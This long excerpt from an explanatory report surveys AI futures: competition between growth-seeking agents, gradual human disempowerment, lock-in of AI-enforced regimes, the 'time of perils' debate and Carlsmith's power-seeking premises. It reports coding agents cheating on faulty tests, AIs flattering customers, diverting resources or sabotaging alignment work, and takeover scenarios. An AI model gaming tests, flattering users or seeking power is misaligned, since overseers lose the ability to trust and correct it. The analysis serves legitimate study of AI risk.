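Exposure to cheating doesn't make every model cheat. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, but when Vaid showed an accepted cheat to 84 agents running Claude Opus 5.5, all of them reported the faulty test. The long-run outcome would depend on which models customers choose. Competition could favour honesty if customers check the work properly. But if they pay for any code that passes the visible tests, an honest model could lose business to a dishonest one, and developers would have a reason to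 copy the dishonest one.

### What would it cost to stop competing?

The obvious remedy for locusts is to prevent anyone from creating them, or to stop them before they become powerful. Carlsmith suggests that this might require limits on reproduction, space travel, military power or even technological progress. This frightens him, and he compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. Whoever had the power to stop locusts could also stop harmless newcomers, which might lead to tyranny or to a world where nobody learned anything new.

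Assadi has the same worry about a world government, since a tyranny with no outside rivals could be very hard to dislodge. He also cites Hanson's view that large organisations decay without competition, as old companies and legal systems often do. This leaves open how long a controlled world could last, but even a short-lived one could do terrible damage.

It may also be hard to do anything useful. Assadi points out that if competition determines the course of history, people should doubt that they can change it by making better decisions. Trying to improve coordination between countries looks safer to him than trying to create a world government. Better coordination could end many wasteful races, and would be worth pursuing even if locusts never appeared.

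Hanson would accept some change in values rather than risk putting one AI in charge of everything. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require substantial restraint on competition, at least from "locusts", agents that value only growth. They disagree partly about how bad unrestrained competition would be and partly about whether restraint can stay narrow. A ban on locusts would leave most markets, elections and scientific rivalries alone, but somebody would have to enforce it everywhere and make sure the enforcers didn't come to value power for its own sake.

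## Do people keep influence once AI does the work?

People could lose their influence simply because companies, governments and cultures stop needing them, even if nothing like a locust appears. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could cause this, and that the loss may be permanent.

### The argument, claim by claim

When you buy a coffee, you rely on farmers, drivers and baristas who mostly don't know you. They serve you because you have money, which you probably have because you can do useful work too. Kulveit and colleagues point out that labour has received about 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and that consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output. People do most of the work, and what they want largely determines what the economy produces.

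In their paper, "alignment" also covers how well an economy, a state or a culture satisfies what people want. They make six claims about these systems, and add that the loss would be permanent:

| Claim | Type |
|---|---|
| Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees it. | About the present |
| People keep them that way deliberately, for example by voting, and also simply by being needed. | About the present |
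| As AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. | Path |
| Where a system already rewards harm, AI will chase those rewards more effectively than people do. | Path |
| Trouble in one system makes the others worse. | Path |
| People end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. | End state |
| They never recover. | End state |

The third claim is conditional, so the argument must also assume a technological end state in which AI outcompetes people in almost every role. Calculators never did this because somebody still had to know which sum to do. If many essential jobs always needed people, the process would stop partway.

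The loss could be relative or absolute. In the relative version, people might be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the states they live in. In the absolute version, AI-run businesses outbid humans for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

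*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that people are permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and never again have a realistic way to restore it. Shareholders, for example, let managers make nearly every decision but can still replace them. Evidence that people are delegating more to AI therefore supports only the first condition.

### No takeover required

In this scenario, people lose influence even if every AI does what its owner asks. A company lets AI choose its suppliers because AI chooses faster, and a rival that insists on human approval loses customers. The company then lobbies against rules that would slow it down, as companies already do. No person or AI has to want people to lose power, so Thorstad's objections to arguments about power-seeking AI don't apply.

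People could lose influence even if no single company or state comes to dominate. Competition between companies and between states puts those that hold back from replacing people with AI at a disadvantage, so a lasting balance of power could make the problem worse. A singleton, meaning a single dominant power, might be able to stop this loss of influence, but it would bring its own dangers.

### A state that no longer needs its citizens

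Governments need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight, and even a dictator needs police officers who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped make states more responsive to their citizens. A government that wants skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that wants a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights.

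AI could weaken these ties one at a time, starting with taxes. Suppose a government gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxing people's work, and abolishing elections would cause strikes and emigration that cut this income by a third, or 20 per cent of total revenue. If AI profits later supply nearly all the revenue and taxes on work only 5 per cent, the same strikes and emigration would cost the government less than 2 per cent.

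Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government can't safely mistreat their families. Automated security forces could remove both limits, and AI surveillance might detect a protest before it starts. Officials and judges also use discretion when they apply the law. If AI replaces them, laws could become too complex for anyone to follow without AI help.

Each decision to replace people with AI would have an ordinary justification. AI administrators might be cheaper and take no bribes, and a state that kept slower human staff could fall behind its rivals. Elections might continue, but voters would have less to withhold from a government that ignored them.

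The closest existing examples are rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI models, compares AI-funded states to them. It says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but that isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Those two fit the relative version better, since many of their citizens live comfortably but have little political power.

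Norway has plenty of oil and is firmly democratic, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and its government still depends on working taxpayers. This somewhat supports the paper's advice to pass AI taxes early, while governments still have a reason to care what citizens want. However, a government that depends on AI taxes is also the danger described in the argument.

Under this mechanism, governments would lose one important reason to look after people, but they might still have others, such as constitutions, elections and officials' consciences. Kulveit and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much governments' dependence on people helps to protect those people, because nobody has ever seen a society without it. For the same reason, nobody knows how well the other protections would work alone.

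### Can the systems protect each other?

Voters may restrain the state, and the state may restrain companies, but influence can also do harm, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their wealth to shape laws and public attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. The state stops depending on people who lose their jobs to AI, and if it supports them all, they depend on it more than ever.

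Culture could also lose a safeguard against harmful ideologies. These have always needed living followers, so a movement that ruined its followers tended to die out. AI could keep spreading an ideology even after its followers were ruined. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as an early and mostly harmless example. Stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

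In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account includes only feedback that makes things worse. People form movements, and threatened workers have often resisted, from the Luddites who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be good at organising. Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread evenly, because the United States, China and the European Union have very different institutions.

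This is a good reason to expect a bumpier path but a weaker reason to expect a different end state, since the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived and strikes work only while employers need the strikers. To resist effectively, people will probably have to act before AI can replace them. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that countries that hold back from adopting AI would become poorer and weaker than those that don't.

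### Is handing over control a mistake?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Tom Davidson argues that giving decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is aligned, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. If AI had better motives and judgement, leaving big decisions to people might be like leaving them to a ten-year-old. People would decide less but get more of what they wanted. Some would still object, as Teslo does to a benevolent AI ruler, because they value making their own decisions.

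Davidson also thinks people could deal with many of the problems as they emerge. A sudden takeover might leave no time to respond, but a gradual process would give people years to study what was going wrong, with help from powerful AI. Millions of AI researchers could also work on alignment. Davidson therefore doubts that AI would remain slightly misaligned for long. It would either be aligned enough to help fix its own faults or misaligned enough to sabotage the work, in which case the problem would be the older worry about power-seeking AI.

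But people don't always stop a harmful process when they see it. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied that leaders might knowingly accept a deal in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and then their AI takes over. Once some leaders accept, others may have to do the same to keep up.

Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the argument and found it more convincing than he expected. His story has about 20 leading AI companies and several rival power blocs. The AIs don't seek power, but they use more than 99 per cent of the resources they handle for their own purposes. People who want to compete have to use these AIs anyway. Most customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down the danger, and many come to believe that AI deserves to inherit the world.

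He still guesses that if developers solve alignment, a future in which *everyone* loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. With honest AI advisers, they would probably foresee losing power and have every reason to cooperate to prevent it.

### Living off capital

People might also keep economic power without working. Davidson points out that, by default, humans will own the data centres and factories. If AIs earn no wages, all income will go to people. If they do, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 per cent and give people the money.

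Not everyone would benefit equally. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay later expanded into the series *The Intelligence Curse*, argues that replacing labour with AI would entrench existing powers and give society less reason to care about people. Ownership is already very unequal. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. A coefficient of 0 means perfect equality, and 1 means one person has everything.

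In a comment on Davidson's essay, Kulveit gave several reasons why even the owners might lose out. They would find it hard to hold a stake in everything that matters while technology is transforming the economy, just as England's landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. Property and taxes also work only if the state enforces them, so people would rely more on the state. Davidson asked why they would rely on it more, since property already depends on the state completely. Another commenter answered that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

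Kulveit also argued that you don't necessarily control money collected in your name. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer decides what to tax or how to spend the revenue. A critic replied that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later British monarchs gave way partly because they had seen what could happen if they refused. The example shows that someone can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, but the history looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss of control.

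Capital ownership is therefore a good reason to doubt that all people would lose economic power, but this reason barely applies to people who own almost nothing.

### Aligned with whom?

Much of the disagreement is about how well aligned the AI is assumed to be. Kulveit says the argument holds even if AI "does what the developer wants and approves" and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Davidson thinks that with such AI, relatively little danger of people losing influence would remain. They agree that the danger would disappear if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, but that is close to true by definition.

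An AI can also serve one party at another's expense. If a company asks an AI to make its app as addictive as possible and the AI succeeds, the AI is aligned with the company but not with the users who become addicted.

Kulveit raises the same question about governments. If their AIs serve the state as an institution, politicians may end up just approving what the AIs propose. If the AIs serve the president personally, the country may become a dictatorship. Davidson asks why politicians wouldn't see the first outcome coming and change the AIs' goals, and why AIs loyal to the state wouldn't pursue its official aim of protecting its people. These are fair questions about a well-run state, but they are less reassuring about one whose leaders are happy for everyone else to lose influence, and Davidson accepts that this could happen.

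### What the economic models assume

Economists have recently built several models of how full automation would affect wages. Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work and that computing power keeps growing. Wages then approach the cost of the computing needed to do the same job, and labour's share of output approaches zero. In a simple version, output is proportional to computing plus labour, and one worker does as much as one unit of computing. Labour's share is then 10 per cent with 9 units of computing per worker and 0.1 per cent with 999, although the wage is the same in both cases.

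In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI's effect on wages depends on how easily it can replace labour. If AI is an imperfect substitute, as in the model's main version, wages rise even as labour's share of income falls. For example, if output per worker doubles and labour's share drops from 60 to 40 per cent, the average wage rises by a third. If AI is a perfect substitute, wages fall.

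*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) assumes that making AI still requires human labour. Under that assumption, workers who compete with AI earn less, but wages rise faster than GDP for those whose work complements it, and the right taxes could leave every worker better off. This result might not hold if AI could build more AI without human help.

Growiec and colleagues show how much can depend on one number. An example of their model combines human thinking, H, and AI thinking, A, into a total, S:

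S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)A^ω)^(1/ω)

Here β is the weight on human thinking, and ω measures how easily human and AI thinking can replace each other. Suppose β is 0.5, H is 1 and A grows from 1 to 100. If ω is −1, AI is a tool that needs people, so S doesn't quite double, and people receive 99 per cent of what the economy pays for thinking. If ω is 1, AI can replace people completely, so S rises about 50-fold, and people receive 1 per cent.

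If AI fully replaces human work, the computers and robots it runs on become the scarce resource, instead of thinking. Almost all income goes to the owners of this hardware, and even AI software's share shrinks towards zero. Taxing software would therefore raise little. Once software earns 1 per cent of income, a tax that takes all of it raises 1 per cent of output, whereas a 20 per cent tax on capital income raises nearly 20 per cent. Growiec and colleagues favour taxing capital to fund a basic income, or giving everyone a capital stake that they can't sell.

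These policies assume that people own the capital and that AI respects their property. Growiec and colleagues also consider what happens if AIs own capital and invest for themselves. The human economy's share of the total then shrinks toward zero, even if the AIs respect human property. If they stop respecting it, redistribution policy becomes irrelevant.

Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, complains that most such models take secure property and stable human preferences for granted. He also criticises the idea that comparative advantage will keep people in work, which holds that it pays to hire people even if AI does everything better, because AI's time is better spent elsewhere. If anyone can start another copy of the AI, a worker is worth no more than the copy costs to run. That could be one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage, and the trouble of working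 with a slow human could push the value of the work to zero.

Kulveit imagines an analysis that makes ten crucial assumptions, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is only 0.6 per cent. This is a useful warning, but the calculation treats the assumptions as independent, and a model can reach the right conclusion even if some of them are wrong. The warning also applies to gloomy forecasts, including gradual disempowerment.

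### The search for a good equilibrium

The four organisers of the first post-AGI workshop, in July 2025, had all co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*, so their pessimism about the workshop's results isn't independent support for the paper. David Duvenaud told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that nobody had yet proposed a plausible trajectory that respects human interests. He didn't think humanity was obviously doomed, but the best plan still seemed to him to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

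One speaker, Richard Ngo, was more hopeful. He expected future beings to differ enormously in power and intelligence, and suggested aiming for healthy unequal relationships, like the one between parent and child. Kulveit uses the same comparison as a warning. Parents can easily change what a five-year-old wants, which is partly why the law protects children from some kinds of influence, and adults might need similar protection from AI.

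After the second workshop, in December 2025, one of the hosts reported that nobody had a good answer to how the world could be good for people after AGI, though participants were starting to agree on useful ways to approach the question. They also discussed a global basic income, which at $10 a day per person would cost about $30 trillion a year, more than a quarter of current world output. A commenter replied that AI would create so much wealth that 1 per cent of AI companies could pay for it. The host answered that people would have to set it up either before that wealth existed or afterwards, when those who needed it might have little bargaining power.

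Another participant said there had been little detailed discussion of economics and politics, mostly because it is nobody's job to think about them. The lack of a convincing plan is therefore only weak evidence that no good equilibrium exists. The organisers were still looking for one before the third workshop, in May 2026, though their announcement listed a talk by Paul Christiano called "A typical, reasonably-good future".

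## Would the end state last?

An equilibrium that collapsed after a generation would do much less good or harm than one that lasted. Suppose civilisation could last a million years. A worldwide tyranny that fell after two centuries would be terrible to live through, but it would take up only 0.02 per cent of that time. If it never fell, it could take up nearly all of that time, which would make it an existential catastrophe rather than a severe but temporary loss.

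To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime could have at most about a one in 1.4 million chance of collapsing in any given year. Anyone who calls an end state permanent therefore has to explain what would make the yearly chance of change so low.

Writers call this lock-in, meaning that values or institutions become fixed so firmly that they persist for a very long time. Their definitions differ. According to *What is lock in*, the physicist Jess Riedel defined it in 2021 as a singleton run by AGI whose values never change. *AGI and Lock-in*, a report that Riedel wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman, uses a broader definition. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run fate was uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. By this definition, even a world that swings between boom and bust forever could be locked in.

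### How AI could make a regime permanent

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a wide variety of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, but they don't claim that anybody will do it.

Their argument starts with how information could be preserved. The founders of a state can leave a written constitution, but later readers will disagree about what it means. With AGI, they could leave a mind that answers questions about cases they never imagined. This mind would be a digital file, so its keepers could protect it with error correction. For example, they could store five copies of every bit (each 1 or 0 in the file) and reset all five to the majority value once a day. An error would then last only if at least three of the five copies flipped on the same day. If each copy has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any day,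 a million gigabytes of data would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of one or more lasting errors in a billion years. Keeping five copies at each of five sites would guard against local accidents and take 25 times the original storage, which is affordable for a few crucial minds.

Next, something has to interpret the values and enforce them. The philosopher Will MacAskill retells this part of the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A government that wanted to fix its constitution forever could train an AGI to enforce it, and make police and military robots that obeyed the constitution and stopped anyone from building disloyal ones. The AGIs in daily use might change their goals as they learned, so the government would occasionally reload the stored original to check that their goals still matched. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could consult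 Madison and Hamilton.

This step assumes that developers can solve alignment. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suspect that they could with enough time and effort. If developers fail but keep building more powerful systems, the three expect misaligned AI to end up in charge. That outcome wouldn't necessarily be permanent either, because a ruling AI that didn't know how to pass on its goals would have the same trouble aligning its successors that people had aligning it.

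Finally, the regime must have no rival able to overthrow it. If it dominated the world's economy and armed forces, it could build enough loyal AIs to outnumber everyone else and watch anybody who might become a threat. Natural disasters would rarely endanger it. The worst ones threaten civilisation mainly by blocking sunlight with dust for a few years, and the regime could use other sources of energy. It would have to leave Earth within a few billion years because the Sun will expand. After that, the three authors see only a few limits, such as powerful aliens and usable energy eventually running out.

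### Mistakes, factions and strangers

Error correction protects a file from corruption, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the file correctly. One critic of the report imagined a civilisation that had locked in the goal of producing as much happiness as possible. One of its AIs finds an argument that a new kind of mind would be twice as happy for the same resources. The argument is wrong, but it relies on a flaw in reasoning that all the civilisation's AIs share. Backup copies have the same flaw, so they can't correct the mistake, and the AIs all accept the argument and start filling the universe with something worthless.

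A cautious civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many different conditions and have many kinds of minds check it. A more extreme one could forbid its AIs to do philosophy. But the critic pointed out that new technology often raises philosophical questions, so it may be hard to ban philosophy and keep inventing things. And few people would want to lock in their values if the only reliable way to do so wasted 99 per cent of what the universe could offer by those values.

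A regime can also break up from within. If its AIs' goals drift in different directions, they may split into factions, and a more united enemy could defeat them one by one. This gives every regime a reason to prevent drift, whatever it values, but it may fail to.

Aliens are harder to assess. MacAskill thinks there is around a 50 per cent chance that they would eventually settle our part of the cosmos if life on Earth died out. Aliens who would settle an empty region might also reach an occupied one, and they could be stronger than a regime that had defeated all its rivals at home.

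### Why has so little lasted until now?

History suggests that very little lasts, and many people conclude that the effects of anything we do now, short of causing extinction, will eventually disappear. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Societies have kept changing for particular reasons, and he argues that technology could remove several of them.

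Death limits how long a dictator can rule. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind into a computer in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself and ruled indefinitely. A society's values also change over generations because children don't simply inherit their parents' values. But most future minds will probably be AIs, and whoever designs them can choose their values. A dictator might not even need secret police if every citizen were built to be loyal. People might also edit their own minds. A zealot could make his faith immune to any future evidence, and others might do the same under social pressure.

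Rulers wouldn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for only ten years but uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, with each stage twice as long as the last. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After 17 stages, the government would have ruled for more than a million years. If each stage had a 10 per cent chance of failure, it would have only about a 17 per cent chance of getting through all 17. If the chance of failure started at 10 per cent and halved at each stage, it would have about an 81 per cent chance. To last, a regime therefore has to keep securing more time and also get safer faster than the stages get longer, or at least almost that fast.

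MacAskill thinks an end state could last even if its rulers were able to change course. In many of the cases that worry him most, they could do so at any time but never do. Whether they change course depends on what they want, which we can't infer from technology. He points to the many rulers who have purged their opponents as evidence that some will try to hold on to power.

He is a leading advocate of the idea that lock-in could come soon. He estimates that what happens this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future might be, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That is a large share for one century, but it leaves about two thirds of the variance for later.

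### When there is nothing left to invent

Inventions have often upset stable social orders. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. Many forecasts that an end state will last therefore assume technological maturity, the point at which civilisation has developed essentially every important technology possible.

Suppose each major invention has a 1 per cent chance of bringing down the existing order. If 100 remain to be made, the order has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all, after which this danger is over. If 1,000 remain, the chance is only about 1 in 23,000. If inventions never stop and never get less disruptive, the order is certain to fall eventually. Faster progress does not change these odds, but it brings the last invention sooner. If AI compresses thousands of years of invention into a few decades, as MacAskill thinks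 it might, a stable order could arrive surprisingly early.

Maturity would also improve planning. A ruler who knew every possible weapon could prepare for all of them, and advanced AI would make blunders less likely. But a mature civilisation could still split into factions or meet aliens, and its rulers could change their minds.

Whether an end state lasts also depends on whether the final technologies favour attack or defence. If defence is much easier, many independent powers could survive side by side, and whoever held a star system first could keep it indefinitely. MacAskill notes that how space is first divided would then matter enormously, whether by auction, agreement or "finders keepers". If attack is easier, a singleton might last, but a balance of power probably wouldn't. Technological maturity makes it easier to preserve whatever arrangement is stable under the final technologies,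 good or bad.

Nobody knows whether the list of important inventions is finite, or how long it is. MacAskill makes the weaker claim that discoveries should slow down as fewer remain. A slowdown would help the end state last, as long as the later discoveries aren't also the most disruptive.

### Could a good outcome end the danger for good?

The same reasoning has a hopeful version. Many people who worry about AI believe humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which existential risk is high but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The idea is usually credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan. EA Forum's *Duration of the time of perils* lists Shulman's reasons for expecting this fall in risk. Settlements in space would survive disasters on Earth, aligned AI would block misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction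 for billions of years. Shulman expects the world to keep changing until it reaches a stable state.

AI police that can enforce a good treaty for a billion years could enforce a tyrant's laws for just as long. So someone who dismisses the risk of permanent dictatorship because nothing lasts should also doubt that one success with AI would keep people safe forever.

Thorstad shows how much depends on this in *High risk, low reward* (2023). In his simplest model, every century humanity survives is worth the same amount, v, and each century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

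v × (1 − r)/r

At a risk of 1 per cent per century, the expected future is 99 centuries. Removing all of this century's risk but leaving later risks unchanged would raise it to 100, a gain of one century. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the expected future is four centuries, and removing this century's risk would raise it to five, also a gain of one. Removing the larger risk is worth no more because the world would still be so likely to end soon afterwards.

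The result changes if later risk falls. The table uses Thorstad's time of perils model, with a 1 per cent risk this century and a constant risk afterwards.

| Risk in each later century | Expected future with this century's risk | Expected future without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 centuries | 100 centuries | 1 century |
| 0.1% | 990 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.0001% | 990,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

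The person does the same good deed in every row, but it is worth 10,000 times as much in the last row as in the first. Almost all of the value in the last row comes from the assumption about what happens later.

The dangerous period also has to be short. Suppose risk is 20 per cent per century until it drops to 0.1 per cent, and an intervention cuts this century's risk by a tenth. Thorstad calculates that the cut is worth 16 centuries if the danger lasts for two centuries, but only 0.4 if it lasts for 20, because humanity probably won't survive 20 centuries at that risk. If later centuries are worth more than this one, the cut is worth more too, but very high risk still limits its value.

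Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting risk to fall by so much. Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser, and the philosopher Toby Ord hopes that it will become more united and patient. Thorstad replies that several countries each contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so uniting everyone would multiply the number of people their governments care about by at most 20. That isn't enough to cut risk by the huge factor the argument needs. Moving into space would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at about one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk overall.

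He also examines an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety until the risk almost disappears. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the time of perils. But in the model, the danger comes from consumption, while most people who expect catastrophe blame new technology. Safety research can create dangers too. A device that deflects asteroids away from Earth, for example, could also deflect them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, which they have seldom done.

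Thorstad, however, uses a footnote to set aside the argument that matters most here, which is that AI itself could end the time of perils, perhaps by putting one agency in charge. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* gives this argument low credence. It warns that anyone who justified work on existential risk by this argument alone might be relying on a probability below 1 per cent.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that Thorstad's conclusion holds only if there is almost no chance that risk will ever fall to almost nothing. If the table's last row has a 1 per cent chance and the first row has the remaining 99, the expected gain from removing this century's risk is about 101 centuries, nearly all of it from the last row. At 10 per cent, it is about 1,000. This is a good reply to anyone who treats constant risk as certain. But someone who gives the last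 row 1 per cent is relying on a small chance of an enormous gain, and reasonable people disagree about how much weight to give such chances.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. That seems right, and it counts against being sure that risk will stay at 1 per cent, because humanity would then have practically no chance of lasting that long.

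The risk from AI may also not recur every century. If people build superintelligence once and keep control of it, they may face that risk again only if a disaster destroys their technology and they have to rebuild it. With a 10 per cent chance of losing control each time and a 10 per cent chance of such a disaster, the possibility of a second attempt would add about one percentage point to the total risk. This is a reason to expect the risk from AI to fall, but it doesn't apply to engineered pandemics or weapons nobody has invented yet. Those threats would become harmless only if the people or AIs in charge kept stopping them forever.

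### How bad would a lasting state be?

A permanent end state would be much less frightening if everyone would eventually come to want what is truly good, because even a dictator would reflect, see what was best and do it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse report that a surprising number of their early readers believed something like this.

They argue that today's moral agreement is a poor guide to whether people will agree later. Nearly everybody favours health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose, but once everyone has plenty of both, people will have to decide what to use them for. Someone who thinks the best life is pure bliss and someone who thinks it is getting what you want both support hospitals today, but they might build very different civilisations. Past moral progress is not a reliable guide either. Many victories came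 because mistreated people protested, but chickens and digital servants designed to enjoy their work won't protest.

AI advisers could correct people's factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which would settle some disagreements. But politicians already tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and future rulers could do the same. Great wealth might make people more generous, since there is only so much they can spend on themselves, but the evidence so far is weak. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of what their fortunes might earn.

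MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument against expecting moral convergence is a dilemma about the nature of morality. If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, people may find those truths so strange that they refuse to act on them. If there are none, nothing would lead people who start from different values to the same answer, however long they reflect. A defender of convergence could reply that human beings start out fairly alike, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think this similarity is too slight to settle questions such as which of countless possible experiences are best.

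They are more hopeful about compromise. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar sort of utopia, and a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, giving both almost everything they want. This works because the groups want different things. Two groups that both want every galaxy, for incompatible purposes, would have much less to trade, and agents that care only about growth would be especially difficult partners. Threats could also ruin a bargain. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless those who do care hand over resources, and carrying out even a few such threats might destroy much of the future's value.

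MacAskill guesses that if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve 5 to 10 per cent of the value it could have, up from his earlier estimate of below 1 per cent. The estimate depends heavily on his and Moorhouse's view that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. Someone who thinks that a free, happy and prosperous society already achieves most of what matters could accept everything they say about disagreement and still be fairly optimistic.

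If MacAskill's guess is roughly right, many lasting states would be neither wonderful nor worthless. He and Assadi use this point in Forethought's *Against Maxipok* to dispute Bostrom's view that people who want to improve the long-term future should focus overwhelmingly on existential risk. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and, if it survives, would achieve 10 per cent of the possible value. Guaranteeing survival would raise the future's expected value by a quarter, but improving the surviving world from 10 to 20 per cent would double it. That improvement may be much harder to achieve than guaranteeing survival.

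Even extinction has to be judged against what would come next. MacAskill thinks that if people died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not evolve and rebuild civilisation. An AI that took over would probably build a civilisation of its own, so its takeover is a lasting loss only if that civilisation would be worse than the one people would have built. MacAskill expects most readers to think it would be. But he argues that anyone willing to make that judgement has no obvious reason to refuse to compare a future led by the United States with one led by China.

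## How far do the conclusions move when the assumptions change?

When an argument puts a probability on each of its steps, anyone can change one number and recalculate. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is the best-known argument of this kind about AI. It estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 caused by AI systems that people have lost control of.

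### Carlsmith's six premises

The report is about AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or political strategy, make plans to achieve objectives, and understand what gaining power over people would do for them. Each estimate below assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last column shows what the final answer would be if the premise in that row were 99 per cent certain and the other estimates stayed the same.

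| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's estimate | Final answer if 99% certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 7.8% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 6.4% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 12.7% |
| 4. Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.8% |
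| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.7% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

Multiplying the six estimates gives about 5 per cent:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

In a talk in March 2022, Carlsmith said his estimate had risen above 10 per cent. He had become more worried about premises two to five, but hadn't settled on new numbers for them. Raising each of the four by a little under a fifth, so that 40 per cent becomes about 48 and 80 becomes about 95, is enough to double his original estimate.

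Halving the probability of any one premise halves the overall probability, to 2.6 per cent. Raising a premise's probability has less effect the closer it already is to 100 per cent. Premise six is at 95 per cent, so even certainty about it would barely change the result.

Premises five and six are the end-state claims that the loss of power is permanent and that it is bad. Someone who was certain of both but kept Carlsmith's numbers for the first four premises would put the risk at 13.5 per cent. Someone who was certain of the first four but kept his numbers for the last two would put it at 38 per cent. In this argument, then, doubts about the path lower the estimate more than doubts about the end state do.

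Premise three also relies on an assumption about where AI systems themselves end up. Carlsmith expects a strategic AI with faulty objectives to seek power in most cases, because power is useful for so many objectives. If Thorstad has persuaded a reader otherwise, that reader might halve the probabilities of premises three and four, which would cut the overall probability to 1.3 per cent.

Carlsmith's report doesn't require a sudden leap in capability or assume that a single AI takes over. In the talk, he pointed out that humans as a whole dominate chimpanzees, even though no single human ever took over from them. Refuting the singleton hypothesis might therefore lower the probability of premise five, but most of the argument would still hold.

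The first premise looks much more likely to be true now than it did in 2021. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, mentions an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old geometry conjecture. Even a summary of the model's reasoning ran to 125 pages, which Barak takes as clear evidence that the model can carry out long-term plans. But certainty about the first premise would raise Carlsmith's original estimate only to about 8 per cent. Most of the disagreement is about what happens after people build such systems.

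Carlsmith warns against taking the 5 per cent too seriously. His low and high estimates for the premises gave results from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood.

### Does multiplying understate the risk?

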